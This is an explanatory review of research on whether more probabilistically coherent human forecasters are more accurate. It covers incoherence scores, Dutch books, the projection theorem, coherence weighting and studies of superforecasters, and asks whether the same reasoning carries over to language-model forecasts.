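# Why incoherent human forecasters are less accurate, and whether the same explanation holds for AI models

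## Coherence, accuracy and how they are measured

A set of probability judgments is probabilistically coherent if it follows the rules of probability. Someone who gives a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it won't is incoherent, because the two chances must add up to 100%. In several studies, people with less coherent judgments also tended to be less accurate, meaning that their probabilities were further from the truth. This finding is useful because researchers can check coherence immediately, but often have to wait for the outcome to check accuracy. Some researchers therefore give more coherent judges more weight when averaging a group's judgments, a method they call coherence weighting.

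Large language models, AI systems that generate text, now make forecasts too, and their forecasts also contradict one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns both the Democratic and the Republican party a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. Whether such contradictions are a sign that a person or a model knows less depends on why incoherent people are less accurate and whether the same reason applies to models. Answering this also requires exact definitions of coherence and accuracy, because a forecaster can have either one without the other.

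### Agreement with oneself and agreement with the world

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, call a list of stated probabilities coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event on the list its stated probability. In their weather example, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy". Other rules only set limits. For example, P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) cannot exceed 1, even if "warm or rainy" is not on the list.

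Accuracy is how close stated probabilities are to what happened or, in tasks where the experimenter knows the correct probability, to that probability. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, the philosopher James Joyce treats a degree of belief as an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, so closer estimates are better. The most common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives event E a probability of 0.6 and event F a probability of 0.9, and only F happens, the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.01, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.185.

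Squaring the errors encourages forecasters to report the probabilities they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster who believes that E has a probability of 0.6. Announcing 0.65 instead of 0.6 raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425 if errors are squared, but lowers it from 0.48 to 0.47 if absolute errors are used. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if it gives the honest answer the lowest expected penalty. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, instead measure accuracy by mean absolute error and argue that the choice of measure should depend on how heavily the user wants to punish large mistakes.

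A judge can be coherent without knowing anything. One who answers 0.5 to every claim and 0.5 to its negation always satisfies the rule that the two must sum to 1, and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the facts are. A confident judge can score much worse and still be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. The probabilities that follow from this belief are all consistent with one another, so the forecaster is perfectly coherent but wrong. Collins and colleagues found a practical version of this problem in their data on people, where some judges were coherent only by accident.

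### Two scores for incoherence

Most judges are only partly coherent, so researchers need to measure how incoherent they are. An incoherence score is the distance from a judge's stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, so a coherent judge scores zero. The two versions that matter here measure distance differently.

Collins and colleagues use ordinary Euclidean distance. If a judge states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and the nearest coherent set is y₁, …, yₙ, the score is

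√[(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²].

The other score is based on betting and treats each stated probability as a price at which the judge will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A Dutch book is a combination of such trades that guarantees a profit to a bettor trading against the judge. Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, measures incoherence as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake, which a computer can find quickly by linear programming. He also warns that coherent beliefs may still be terrible.

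If two events A and B cannot both happen, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A or B). In one case from Andrews and Sarkar's study of stock-return forecasts, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for A, 0.3833 for B and 0.8167 for "A or B". The first two sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third.

A bettor can exploit the gap by buying a third of a ticket on A and a third of a ticket on B, and selling a third of a ticket on "A or B". The purchases cost 0.7833/3 and the sale brings in 0.8167/3, which leaves the bettor 0.0334/3, or about 0.011. The bettor keeps this profit whatever happens, because if A or B occurs, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third, and if neither occurs, no more money changes hands. The total stake was one unit, so the guaranteed profit is about 0.011 per unit staked.

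For the Euclidean score, the nearest coherent set is 0.4111 for A, 0.3944 for B and 0.8056 for "A or B". This raises A and B by 0.0111 each and lowers "A or B" by the same amount, so the distance is √3 × 0.0111, or about 0.019.

The size of each change equals the betting profit. Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit always equals another kind of distance from coherence. This distance is the largest change to any one stated number when the numbers are made coherent in the way that keeps that largest change as small as possible. Rounding to four decimal places changes each answer by at most 0.00005, and rounding alone therefore cannot produce a profit above 0.00005. The profit in the example is more than two hundred times that limit.

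When a test consists of this one sum, the Euclidean score is always √3 times the betting profit, so the two rise and fall together. With longer lists of questions, they can move differently. Suppose a judge answers two groups of questions with no logical links between them. The betting profit is the larger of the two groups' profits, so the group with the smaller profit adds nothing. The Euclidean score combines the contradictions in both groups. Neither score can fall when another event is added to the list, so it makes sense to compare two judges only if they answered the same questions.

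Both scores also treat a ten-point gap the same wherever it falls between 0 and 1. A judge who states 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation misses by 0.1, and so does one who states 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues think these cases should count differently, so they use a different arbitrage score with logarithmic prices, which reacts more strongly near certainty. Their formula gives about 0.01 for the first pair and about 0.057 for the second. Profits on that scale are therefore not comparable with the profits per unit staked above. According to the philosophy paper *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022), being open to a Dutch book is a sure sign of a defect, but the size of the possible loss, which betting scores use, is not itself a good measure of how well someone's beliefs guide action.

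### The projection result

One link between coherence and accuracy can be proved mathematically. Replacing an incoherent set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set, a step called projection, reduces the total squared error whatever the outcome, by at least the square of the Euclidean distance between the two sets.

The proof is short and geometric. The judge's n probabilities form a point f in n-dimensional space. Each possible outcome is also a point, v, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that doesn't. The example has three such points: (1, 0, 1) if A happens, (0, 1, 1) if B happens and (0, 0, 0) if neither does. The coherent sets of probabilities are exactly the weighted averages of these outcome points, with the probabilities of the outcomes as weights. They form a shape without dents or holes, in this case a triangle, so a straight line between any two coherent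 points stays inside it.

Let g be the coherent point nearest to f. The total squared error of the judge in outcome v is the squared distance from f to v, and it expands into

‖f − v‖² = ‖f − g‖² + ‖g − v‖² + 2(f − g)·(g − v).

Everything depends on the sign of the last term. Suppose it were negative. Then the direction from g towards v would make an acute angle with the direction from g towards f, and a small step from g towards v would bring us closer to f. That step stays inside the coherent shape, since g and v both belong to it. But g was already the nearest coherent point, so no such step exists, and the last term must be zero or positive. Therefore

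‖f − v‖² ≥ ‖f − g‖² + ‖g − v‖².

The left side is the judge's error and the final term is the error of the corrected version. The judge's error is larger by at least ‖f − g‖², the squared distance between f and g. The total squared errors for the example are as follows.

| What happens | Stated probabilities | Nearest coherent set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5405 | 0.5401 |
| B | 0.5739 | 0.5735 |
| Neither | 0.9739 | 0.9735 |

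The gain is 0.00037 in every row, exactly the squared distance. This is because all three outcome points lie in the same plane as the nearest coherent set, so the inequality becomes Pythagoras's theorem.

The gain can also be larger than the squared distance between the original forecast and the nearest coherent one. Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives E a probability of 0.95 and F a probability of 0.55, although E cannot happen without F. The nearest coherent forecast gives both events a probability of 0.75, and its squared distance from the original is 0.08. If both events happen, or neither does, the correction lowers the squared error by the same 0.08. If F happens without E, it lowers the error by 0.48, from 1.105 to 0.625.

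Other coherent sets can also beat the forecaster every time. For example, 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F does so, but its guaranteed gain is only 0.035. No alternative can guarantee a gain larger than the squared distance, so the squared Euclidean score is the largest gain in accuracy that the forecaster could be certain of. To see why, suppose the outcomes are weighted by their probabilities under g. The average squared error of any set of probabilities h is then ‖h − g‖² plus an amount that is the same for every h. Moving from f to h therefore gains at most ‖f − g‖² on average, and a guaranteed gain cannot exceed the average gain.

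De Finetti first proved the result for squared error. Predd and colleagues prove that, under every proper scoring rule, for any incoherent forecast some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens, and that no forecast always scores better than a coherent one. Hess and Levine restate the theorem and include the size of the guaranteed gain. Each rule has its own measure of distance, and the guarantee does not extend to mean absolute error. In the example, if A happens, the correction raises the total absolute error from 1.167 to 1.178.

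### One judge against another

The projection result compares a judge with a corrected version of the same judge, so it does not establish whether the more coherent of two people is the more accurate. Suppose a claim turns out to be true. The first judge gave it 0.9 and its negation 0.2, which is incoherent, and has a Brier score of 0.025. The second judge gave 0.5 to both, which is coherent, and scores 0.25, ten times worse. Correcting the first judge's answers to 0.85 and 0.15 improves the score to 0.0225. The theorem guarantees only that improvement, which is much smaller than the gap between the two judges. That gap comes from what the first judge knows.

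The inequality does set a minimum for a judge's total squared error. Because the corrected version's error cannot be negative, the total is at least the squared incoherence score. A severely incoherent judge therefore cannot be highly accurate, but a slightly incoherent judge can have almost any level of error, and a perfectly coherent one can have any level at all.

This arithmetic matters more when the contradictions are larger. In the stock-return example, it accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the squared error. But a judge who gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.9 to its negation has a Brier score of 0.41, and correcting both to 0.5 would lower it to 0.25, so incoherence accounts for 39 percent of the error. A researcher who measures coherence and accuracy from the same badly incoherent answers will find them correlated partly for this reason. Collins and colleagues guard against this by correcting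 everyone's judgments first, then testing whether the judges who needed less correction are still more accurate. If they are, the arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, and something about the judges must also link coherence to accuracy.

### How a language model states a probability

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most likely token. At 1, it picks each token with the probability the model computed, so the same prompt can produce different answers. When a model answers "0.4000", it generates that number as text, like the rest of its output, and the number is not taken from the probabilities the model computes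 for tokens.

Andrews and Sarkar use a typical procedure. They give the model a standing instruction to act as a probabilistic forecaster. In the prompt, they then supply sixty days of returns for one stock, name a single event and ask for its probability as a number between 0 and 1, to four decimal places. If the reply is malformed or the model refuses, they repeat the request. They set the temperature, which affects how random the answers are, to 1 wherever they could, but the services they used to reach the GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not accept the setting. An experimenter therefore cannot always control this randomness.

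The model answers each question in a separate session, so it cannot see its answers for A and for B when it gives a probability for "A or B". A person filling in a questionnaire, by contrast, may remember an earlier answer and adjust the next one to fit. Paleka and colleagues also query their models separately on each of a group of related questions. Any agreement between the answers therefore has to come from what the model works out afresh each time. The scores still describe responses, and Andrews and Sarkar caution that these may not correspond to anything that deserves to be called the model's beliefs.

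## What studies of human forecasters found

In early research between 1987 and 1994, Wright and colleagues found no consistent correlation between people's coherence and their accuracy in several judgment tasks, among people with different levels of expertise. They concluded in 1994 that a person's coherence might not predict their accuracy.

Two later studies of professionals had similar results. Reyna and Lloyd (2006) found that doctors with more expertise estimated cardiac risk more accurately but no more coherently. The study measured coherence by how often a doctor gave a specific event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it.

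Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 professional economists about prostate cancer. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) describe the scoring in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*. The accuracy score used the economists' estimates of the lifetime risk of getting the disease, which is 17.7%, and of dying from it, which is 2.8%. The coherence score used their estimates of P(C|+), the probability of cancer after a positive test, and P(+|C), the probability of a positive test in someone who has cancer. By Bayes's theorem, P(C|+)/P(+|C) equals P(C)/P(+), which the information in the questionnaire fixed at 0.5. So an economist who thought the test detects 80% of cancers should have put the probability of cancer after a positive test at 40%. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.06, which is close to zero.

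### Objections to the early studies

Collins and colleagues argue that the studies by Wright and colleagues were too small. Studies usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation. With 35 participants, the 1994 study had that chance only if the true correlation was about 0.46 or higher. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 requires about 194 participants.

This objection applies less to the study of economists. With 125 people, the 95% confidence interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.23 to 0.12, which rules out a moderate positive correlation between those two scores. But each economist's coherence score came from a single ratio, which is a crude measure of a person's coherence, and crude measurement pulls any correlation towards zero. Zhu and colleagues, who simulated the study, also think it had little chance of finding a link.

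Collins and colleagues also point out that Wright and colleagues scored coherence and accuracy differently. The coherence score averaged a judge's errors without squaring them, so errors in opposite directions cancelled. For example, if a judge's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.3 on one question and 0.7 on another, the errors of +0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, and the judge looks perfectly coherent despite contradicting themselves both times. The accuracy score squared each error before averaging, so errors could not cancel. A judge who erred in both directions could look coherent but inaccurate, which would hide a real link between coherence and accuracy.

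Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, suggest that the early results were also weak because the studies seldom compared people who differed much in skill. If everyone in a sample is about equally good, there is little difference in skill for coherence to predict.

Researchers disagree on how to interpret some of the other evidence. Collins and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Weaver and Stewart as a sign that coherence and accuracy are linked, while Mellers and colleagues list it among the studies with weak connections. Both descriptions would fit a small positive correlation. Collins and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Weiss and colleagues, which found a strong correlation with accuracy among experienced golfers. But according to Mellers and colleagues, that study measured whether the golfers treated similar cases alike and different cases differently.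 Its result provides little evidence about whether people's probabilities add up.

### The snooker forecasts and the same-judgment confound

The 1994 study by Wright and colleagues also illustrates a problem that can make the link between incoherence and inaccuracy look stronger than it is. The 35 participants, all university students, forecast the quarter-finals, semi-finals and final of the 1989 World Snooker Championship. They gave probabilities for simple events and for three kinds of combination, which the researchers called unions, disjunctions and intersections. The researchers then checked whether the probabilities for the combinations agreed with those for the simple events.

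Collins and colleagues count this study among those that found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues call it the one earlier study with some evidence for a link, because the more coherent students predicted more winners correctly on two of the three measures. To test how much of this could arise by chance, Zhu and colleagues simulated students who knew nothing and drew every probability at random between 0 and 1. They then calculated the same correlations for the simulated students.

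| Coherence measure | Correlation with accuracy, real students | Correlation with accuracy, random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Disjunctions | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Intersections | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Random answers alone produced nearly all of the correlation between coherence and accuracy for unions, and more than half of it for intersections. This is the same-judgment confound, in which coherence and accuracy are correlated because both are measured from the same answers. Perfectly accurate probabilities are always coherent, so a random set of answers that happens to be close to the truth also tends to be close to coherent.

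Suppose a claim is true, and many judges each pick one random number between 0 and 1 as its probability and another as the probability of its negation. Across these judges, the correlation between the incoherence score and the Brier score is about 0.11, so the more coherent judges look more accurate even though they are all guessing. With mean absolute error instead of the Brier score, the correlation is exactly zero. The size of the confound therefore depends on the choice of measures, and researchers need to simulate random answers for the measures they use.

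The correlation for disjunctions passes this check, because random answers produced no correlation there. But it is a single result from 35 students, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.64.

The surest way to avoid the confound is to measure coherence on some questions and accuracy on others. Berg and colleagues did this with the economists and found no correlation, while Zhu and colleagues did it in experiments with poker players and still found a positive one. Collins and colleagues use a different safeguard, which is to correct everyone's judgments first. In the random-number example, this changes the correlation from 0.11 to −0.11, because the correction pulls the most contradictory pairs of answers towards 0.5, where the squared error is never large.

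### Giving coherent judges more weight

Coherence weighting tests the link by using it. If coherent judges are more accurate, a group's average forecast should improve when they count for more. In a typical scheme, the researcher first corrects each judge's answers by projection, and then averages the corrected answers with weights

w = e^(−β × incoherence score).

A perfectly coherent judge gets a weight of 1. The researcher chooses β, and a larger value reduces the weight of incoherent judges more. With β = 5, a judge with an incoherence score of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.08.

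Suppose this judge's corrected probability for a claim is 0.5, and a perfectly coherent judge says 0.9. The plain average is 0.70 and the weighted average is 0.87. If the claim is true, weighting lowers the squared error from 0.09 to about 0.02. If it is false, weighting raises the error from 0.49 to 0.76. Weighting therefore helps only if the coherent judge is usually closer to the truth.

The projection result implies that making each judge's answers coherent would lower the squared error even if coherent people knew no more than anyone else. Only the further gain from giving coherent judges more weight is evidence that they are more accurate.

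In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) developed a method for combining forecasts from experts who contradict themselves and skip some questions. They reported that it outperformed rival methods on real forecasts. Collins and colleagues credit them with showing that giving more weight to more coherent forecasters improves group forecasts about sport and the economy.

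Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, tested a weighted version on a much larger scale, using nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 judges about the 2008 US presidential election. They tried two measures of a judge's credibility, one based on incoherence. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than forecasts given the same kind of correction without weights, so the weights must have carried some information about which judges were more accurate.

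Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, reported an accuracy gain of up to 30% over a plain average. In their study, 58 psychology undergraduates judged statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. For one topic, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was either Armstrong or Aldrin. Thirty students saw the related statements spaced out among other topics, and 28 saw them one after another. Karvetski and colleagues used the answers to the related statements both to correct each student's estimates and to decide how much weight each student received in the average. The 30% is the best result from the two steps together, so it doesn't measure how much the weighting contributed. Mellers and colleagues, who summarize this and similar studies,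 put the gain at "more than 30%", which is higher than the original figure.

The choice of statements matters because people often answer 0.5 when they don't know. Such answers are coherent for a claim and its negation, but not for "Armstrong was first", "Aldrin was first" and "Armstrong or Aldrin was first", where the first two probabilities should add up to the third. With the right set of statements, someone who is guessing therefore gets less weight.

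### An experiment that separates the steps

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, measured the effect of each step separately. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts learned how large each tribe was and how common twelve characteristics were among its members, such as speaking a certain language or having a job. They also learned which of these characteristics the man had. They then judged the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

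The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but on average they added up to 154% among analysts who could use any method and 177% among those who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard technique in intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues compared the analysts' answers with probabilities from Bayes's theorem (8%, 15%, 46% and 31%) and with random numbers. The table gives the mean absolute error at each step.

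| Step | Analysts | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| After correcting each judge | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| After correcting and averaging a large group | 0.09 | about 0.14 |

Correction alone reduced the analysts' error by 35%, and correction with plain averaging reduced it by 61%. But the error of random answers fell by almost the same proportion, because corrected random answers average 25% for each tribe, which is closer to the right answers than most individual guesses. So a large gain from correcting and averaging doesn't show that the judges knew anything. The analysts' average did reflect some knowledge, since it ranked the tribes better as the group grew, while the ranking from random answers did not improve.

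Coherence weighting did slightly worse than equal weighting. Mandel and colleagues had not expected this, and they suggest it happened because the case contained all the information the analysts needed. In the general-knowledge study, by contrast, coherence could also identify people who knew more facts. The analysts may also have differed too little in accuracy for weights to help. When the researchers rescaled each analyst's four numbers to add up to 100% and then shuffled them among the tribes, the average error rose only from 0.13 to 0.16. The answers contained little information about which tribe was most likely, so giving some analysts more weight could not help much.

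*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, by Fan and colleagues (2019), also separates the effect of correcting incoherent judgments from the effect of giving more weight to coherent judges. Participants either stated probabilities directly or judged how likely events were relative to one another, and the researchers calculated probabilities from these comparisons. Correction improved accuracy in every case. More coherent judges were also more accurate, but the gain from weighting depended on how the researchers asked the questions and which weighting formula they used. This gain was larger on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

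That last result suggests that part of the benefit does not carry over to the judge's answers to other questions. Collins and colleagues likewise found that coherence on one task was a limited predictor of accuracy on another. Someone who plans to weight forecasters by their coherence on a few test questions should expect a smaller gain than studies report when they measure coherence and accuracy on the same questions.

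### Superforecasters on tests of probability

The US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored forecasting tournaments in which thousands of people predicted political events over four years. Each year, the organizers named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues compared how some of these superforecasters, less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates with no forecasting experience did on tests of probabilistic reasoning. One survey included 173 superforecasters, 75 less accurate forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and another included 67, 90 and 186, respectively.

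In one of the five problems in the second survey, participants had to estimate how likely it is that a woman with a positive test result has breast cancer. In the group tested, 1% of women have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Out of 1,000 women, about 103 test positive and about 8 of those have cancer, so the answer is about 7.8%. Among superforecasters, 40% came within one percentage point of this answer, compared with 18% of regular forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Superforecasters did best on all five problems. Between 34% and 78% of them solved each one, compared with 13% to 49% of regular forecasters and 5% to 44% of undergraduates.

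Superforecasters were more likely than other people to know or apply Bayes's theorem. Those who didn't had no better intuition for the answer than others who didn't, and superforecasters who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as other people who got it wrong.

The first survey, which tested whether people could choose useful evidence, gave less clear results. On a question about which medical test best distinguishes between two diseases, 77% of superforecasters chose correctly, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. In another task, participants could look at two of four records to work out which of two teams had sent a secret message. Here 41% of superforecasters picked a useful pair, compared with 36% and 32% in the other groups, but these differences were not statistically significant.

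The same-judgment confound cannot explain these results, because the tests were unrelated to the political forecasts. But any of several other differences could have raised the superforecasters' test scores. All the superforecasters had a college degree, and about two thirds had a postgraduate one. Some had training in probability, which the regular forecasters had not received. The superforecasters also worked in teams, while the regular forecasters worked alone.

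The tests also measure something narrower than the incoherence score does. Each problem supplies the numbers and has one right answer, so it tests whether a person can apply a rule of probability when asked to. A forecaster could solve the breast cancer problem and still give contradictory forecasts about an election.

Mellers and colleagues also combined all the tests in each survey into one score, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. These figures are hard to compare with the others because the score included how people interpret phrases such as "almost certain", as well as coherence, and because the sample combined the best forecasters with undergraduates. A sample with such extremes gives higher correlations than one in which most people are in between.

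### The Coherence Forecasting Scale

*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that measures coherence separately from a person's forecasts by testing whether people understand and apply rules of probability. In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people who scored higher on the scale made more accurate forecasts. The scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait or demographic measure the researchers collected.

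A poster on an earlier stage of the project (Ho and Budescu, 2020) reports results for 243 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, who took the coherence scale. Users who scored higher on the scale tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.41 between scale scores and Brier scores, for which lower is better (95% confidence interval about −0.51 to −0.30). In the same group, tests of numeracy and of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an answer that seems obvious, correlated less strongly with accuracy.

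The scale measures a fairly stable quality. When people took another version a week later, their two scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.76. These correlations also mean there is some measurement error in each score, so the link between accuracy and the quality itself is probably a little stronger than 0.41.

Ho (2021), in *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, then used the scores to combine forecasts in two samples, one from Good Judgment Open and one from the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Averaging only the most coherent forecasters' predictions was more accurate than any other method based on test scores. A purely statistical method, which needed no information about the individual forecasters, was more accurate still. But the statistical methods as a group were less stable than the coherence-based ones, which gave similar results for crowds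 of different sizes.

### Coherence compared with intelligence and past accuracy

Intelligence also predicts accuracy, but the published correlations are lower. Mellers and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.23 between accuracy and a test of abstract reasoning among the tournament forecasters. They also cite Weaver and Stewart's study of college students, where intelligence had an average correlation of 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. Because intelligence correlates with both, it may explain some of the link between coherence and accuracy, but probably not all of it. If intelligence were the only connection, the correlation between coherence and accuracy among the students would be roughly 0.17 × 0.28, or 0.05. Accounting for measurement error would raise that estimate, but the gap between 0.05 and 0.41 is large.

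Coherence was the best predictor of accuracy in the three tournaments of Ho and colleagues, which give the fairest comparison because the measures came from the same people. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a broader review, gives some support. It sorts more than 40 measures of forecasting skill into five categories, roughly in order of how well they predict accuracy. Measures based on past accuracy come first, followed by measures of how close a person's forecasts are to the crowd's. Coherence belongs to the third category, which covers what people do when they forecast, and intelligence belongs to the fourth. Because the review ranks whole categories, it does not prove that coherence predicts accuracy better than intelligence does.

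Past accuracy is the best predictor of a forecaster's future accuracy once enough questions have been resolved. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, followed 326 people in a tournament with 188 questions. They scored each person separately on the first and second halves of the questions, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method. This is slightly below the 0.41 for the coherence scale, but each person's record was short because the average participant answered only 14 questions. Intelligence and other traits were useful predictors early in the tournament, but past accuracy became a better one as more questions were resolved. The study did not measure coherence, but in a 2021 talk, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho listed coherence among the predictors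 that past accuracy consistently outperforms.

Coherence tests give a weaker signal of forecasting skill than tournaments do, but they are faster because researchers can score them before any outcome is known. The tournaments that identified superforecasters ran for about nine months a year and asked more than 100 questions.

### The strength and limits of the link

A correlation of 0.41 is substantial for a psychological test but weak as a guide to any one person. If coherence and accuracy both follow a bell curve, the more coherent of two randomly chosen forecasters is also the more accurate about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the correlation is 0.2, the figure is 56%. Coherence is therefore more informative about a large group, where many weak signals add up, than about a choice between two people.

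The figure of 0.41 also comes from an unusual group. The users of Good Judgment Open forecast as volunteers, 83% of those in the study were men, and their average age was 51. The general-knowledge and snooker studies used students. Mellers and colleagues suggest that coherence and accuracy are more closely related among experts than among novices. The results for doctors and economists don't fit this view well, because both groups were highly trained, yet their more coherent members were not more accurate. However, they were experts in medicine and economics and had not been selected for skill at forecasting.

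## Knowledge as the explanation

People who know the answers to several related questions will give answers that agree with one another, because true statements never contradict each other. Collins and colleagues propose this as one of two reasons why giving coherent judges more weight can improve a group's accuracy. They call it the diagnostic route, because coherence helps identify the people who know. In the other, the causal route, people find the right answer by applying the rules of probability.

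### The diagnostic and causal routes

The moon-landing questions illustrate the diagnostic route. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon gives that statement a probability of 1, gives the statement about Buzz Aldrin 0, and gives "Armstrong or Aldrin" 1. These answers are coherent because the first two add up to the third, even if the person never noticed that the questions were related and knows nothing about probability theory. Someone who doesn't know has to guess each time, and might say 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. These answers are incoherent because 0.5 and 0.4 add up to 0.9, not 0.6.

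For the causal route, Collins and colleagues use the Turtle Island problems from *Asking better questions*, by Wu, Meder and colleagues. The fictional island has two species of turtle, Bayosians and Freqosians, which look the same but differ in how often they carry certain forms of two genes. Half of the participants learned how common each species was and how common each gene form was within each species. They then judged how common each form was overall, and how likely a turtle with that form was to be a Bayosian. The other half received this second set of figures and judged the first.

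Suppose that 60% of the turtles are Bayosians, and that 70% of Bayosians and 20% of Freqosians carry form E of one gene. Then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, so half of all turtles carry E. Of these, 0.42/0.50, or 84%, are Bayosians. Nobody can remember these two figures, because the island is invented. But a participant who correctly applies the rules of probability to the percentages in the problem will get both right, while breaking the rules will usually lead to wrong answers.

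Many tasks require both knowledge and reasoning. A student who remembers that Armstrong was the first person to walk on the moon needs only a little reasoning to work out that Aldrin was not. Collins and colleagues expect forecasting to require both too, since a forecaster has to know what is driving events and combine that knowledge correctly.

### Testing the two routes on existing data

Collins and colleagues reanalysed answers from the 58 students in Karvetski and colleagues' general-knowledge study and from 2,858 people in four Turtle Island experiments. They simulated groups of 1 to 100 people by drawing participants at random, so the same person could appear more than once. For each group, they corrected everyone's answers and compared a plain average with one that gave coherent people more weight. They repeated this 1,000 times, using three formulas for the weights and three strengths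 of each formula.

Weighting lowered the mean absolute error by up to 21.4% on general knowledge and up to 38.0% on Turtle Island. Both figures are for groups of 100 and are the best results from many combinations of formula, strength and group size, so the usual gain was smaller.

The general-knowledge figure measures the effect of the weights alone. The correct probability for a factual claim is either 1 or 0, so everyone's errors on that claim are in the same direction. If a claim is true and two people give it 0.9 and 0.5, their errors are 0.1 and 0.5. The plain average, 0.7, has an error of 0.3, which is the average of their errors. Plain averaging therefore doesn't reduce the mean absolute error, and any improvement must come from giving more weight to the more accurate people. On Turtle Island, one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, so plain averaging already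 helps, and the 38.0% is an additional gain.

Collins and colleagues calculated these weights from the same answers they scored for accuracy, which could create the same-judgment confound, but a simple calculation suggests that this does not explain the general-knowledge result. Suppose every student picks three random numbers between 0 and 1 for "Armstrong", "Aldrin" and "Armstrong or Aldrin". After correction, their mean absolute error averages 4/9, or about 0.44. Students whose random numbers happen to be perfectly coherent also average 4/9. Giving them more weight would not improve accuracy, so random guessing of this kind cannot account for the 21.4%.

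The 21.4% comes from a formula that ranks a group's members by their coherence on each topic and gives each a weight of 1/rank¹⁰⁰. The second-ranked member's weight is nearly zero, so the group's answer is practically that of its most coherent member. The most coherent student can differ between the moon landing and the next topic, as one would expect if coherence identifies people who know a particular fact.

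The simulations' standard errors understate the uncertainty in the results. On general knowledge, almost all were below 0.001, but they measure only the variation between repeated draws from the same few dozen students, not how much the results would change with other students.

The Turtle Island result also seems to conflict with the study of British intelligence analysts by Mandel and colleagues, where people could solve the problem with Bayes's theorem but coherence weighting did slightly worse than equal weighting. The results probably differ because the two studies checked different rules. The analysts' four probabilities only had to add up to 100%, so someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would pass. In the Turtle Island study, the check was Bayes's theorem, the rule people needed to solve the problem. The causal route should work only when the coherence test uses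 the rule that produces the right answer.

### Related questions asked together or far apart

The strongest evidence for the diagnostic route is that, in the general-knowledge study, coherence weighting worked better for the 30 students whose related questions were typically about 60 questions apart than for the 28 who answered them one after another.

With groups of two students, every weighting method beat the plain average in at least 82% of the simulations when the questions were spaced out, and in at least 59% when they were together. Weighting beat the average in every simulation once groups reached 11 students with spaced questions, or 27 with the questions together.

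Spacing related questions apart mainly affects students who don't know the answers, because they can no longer adjust one guess to fit another without remembering a number from about 60 questions earlier. Students who know the answers don't need to remember what they said before, so they give coherent answers either way.

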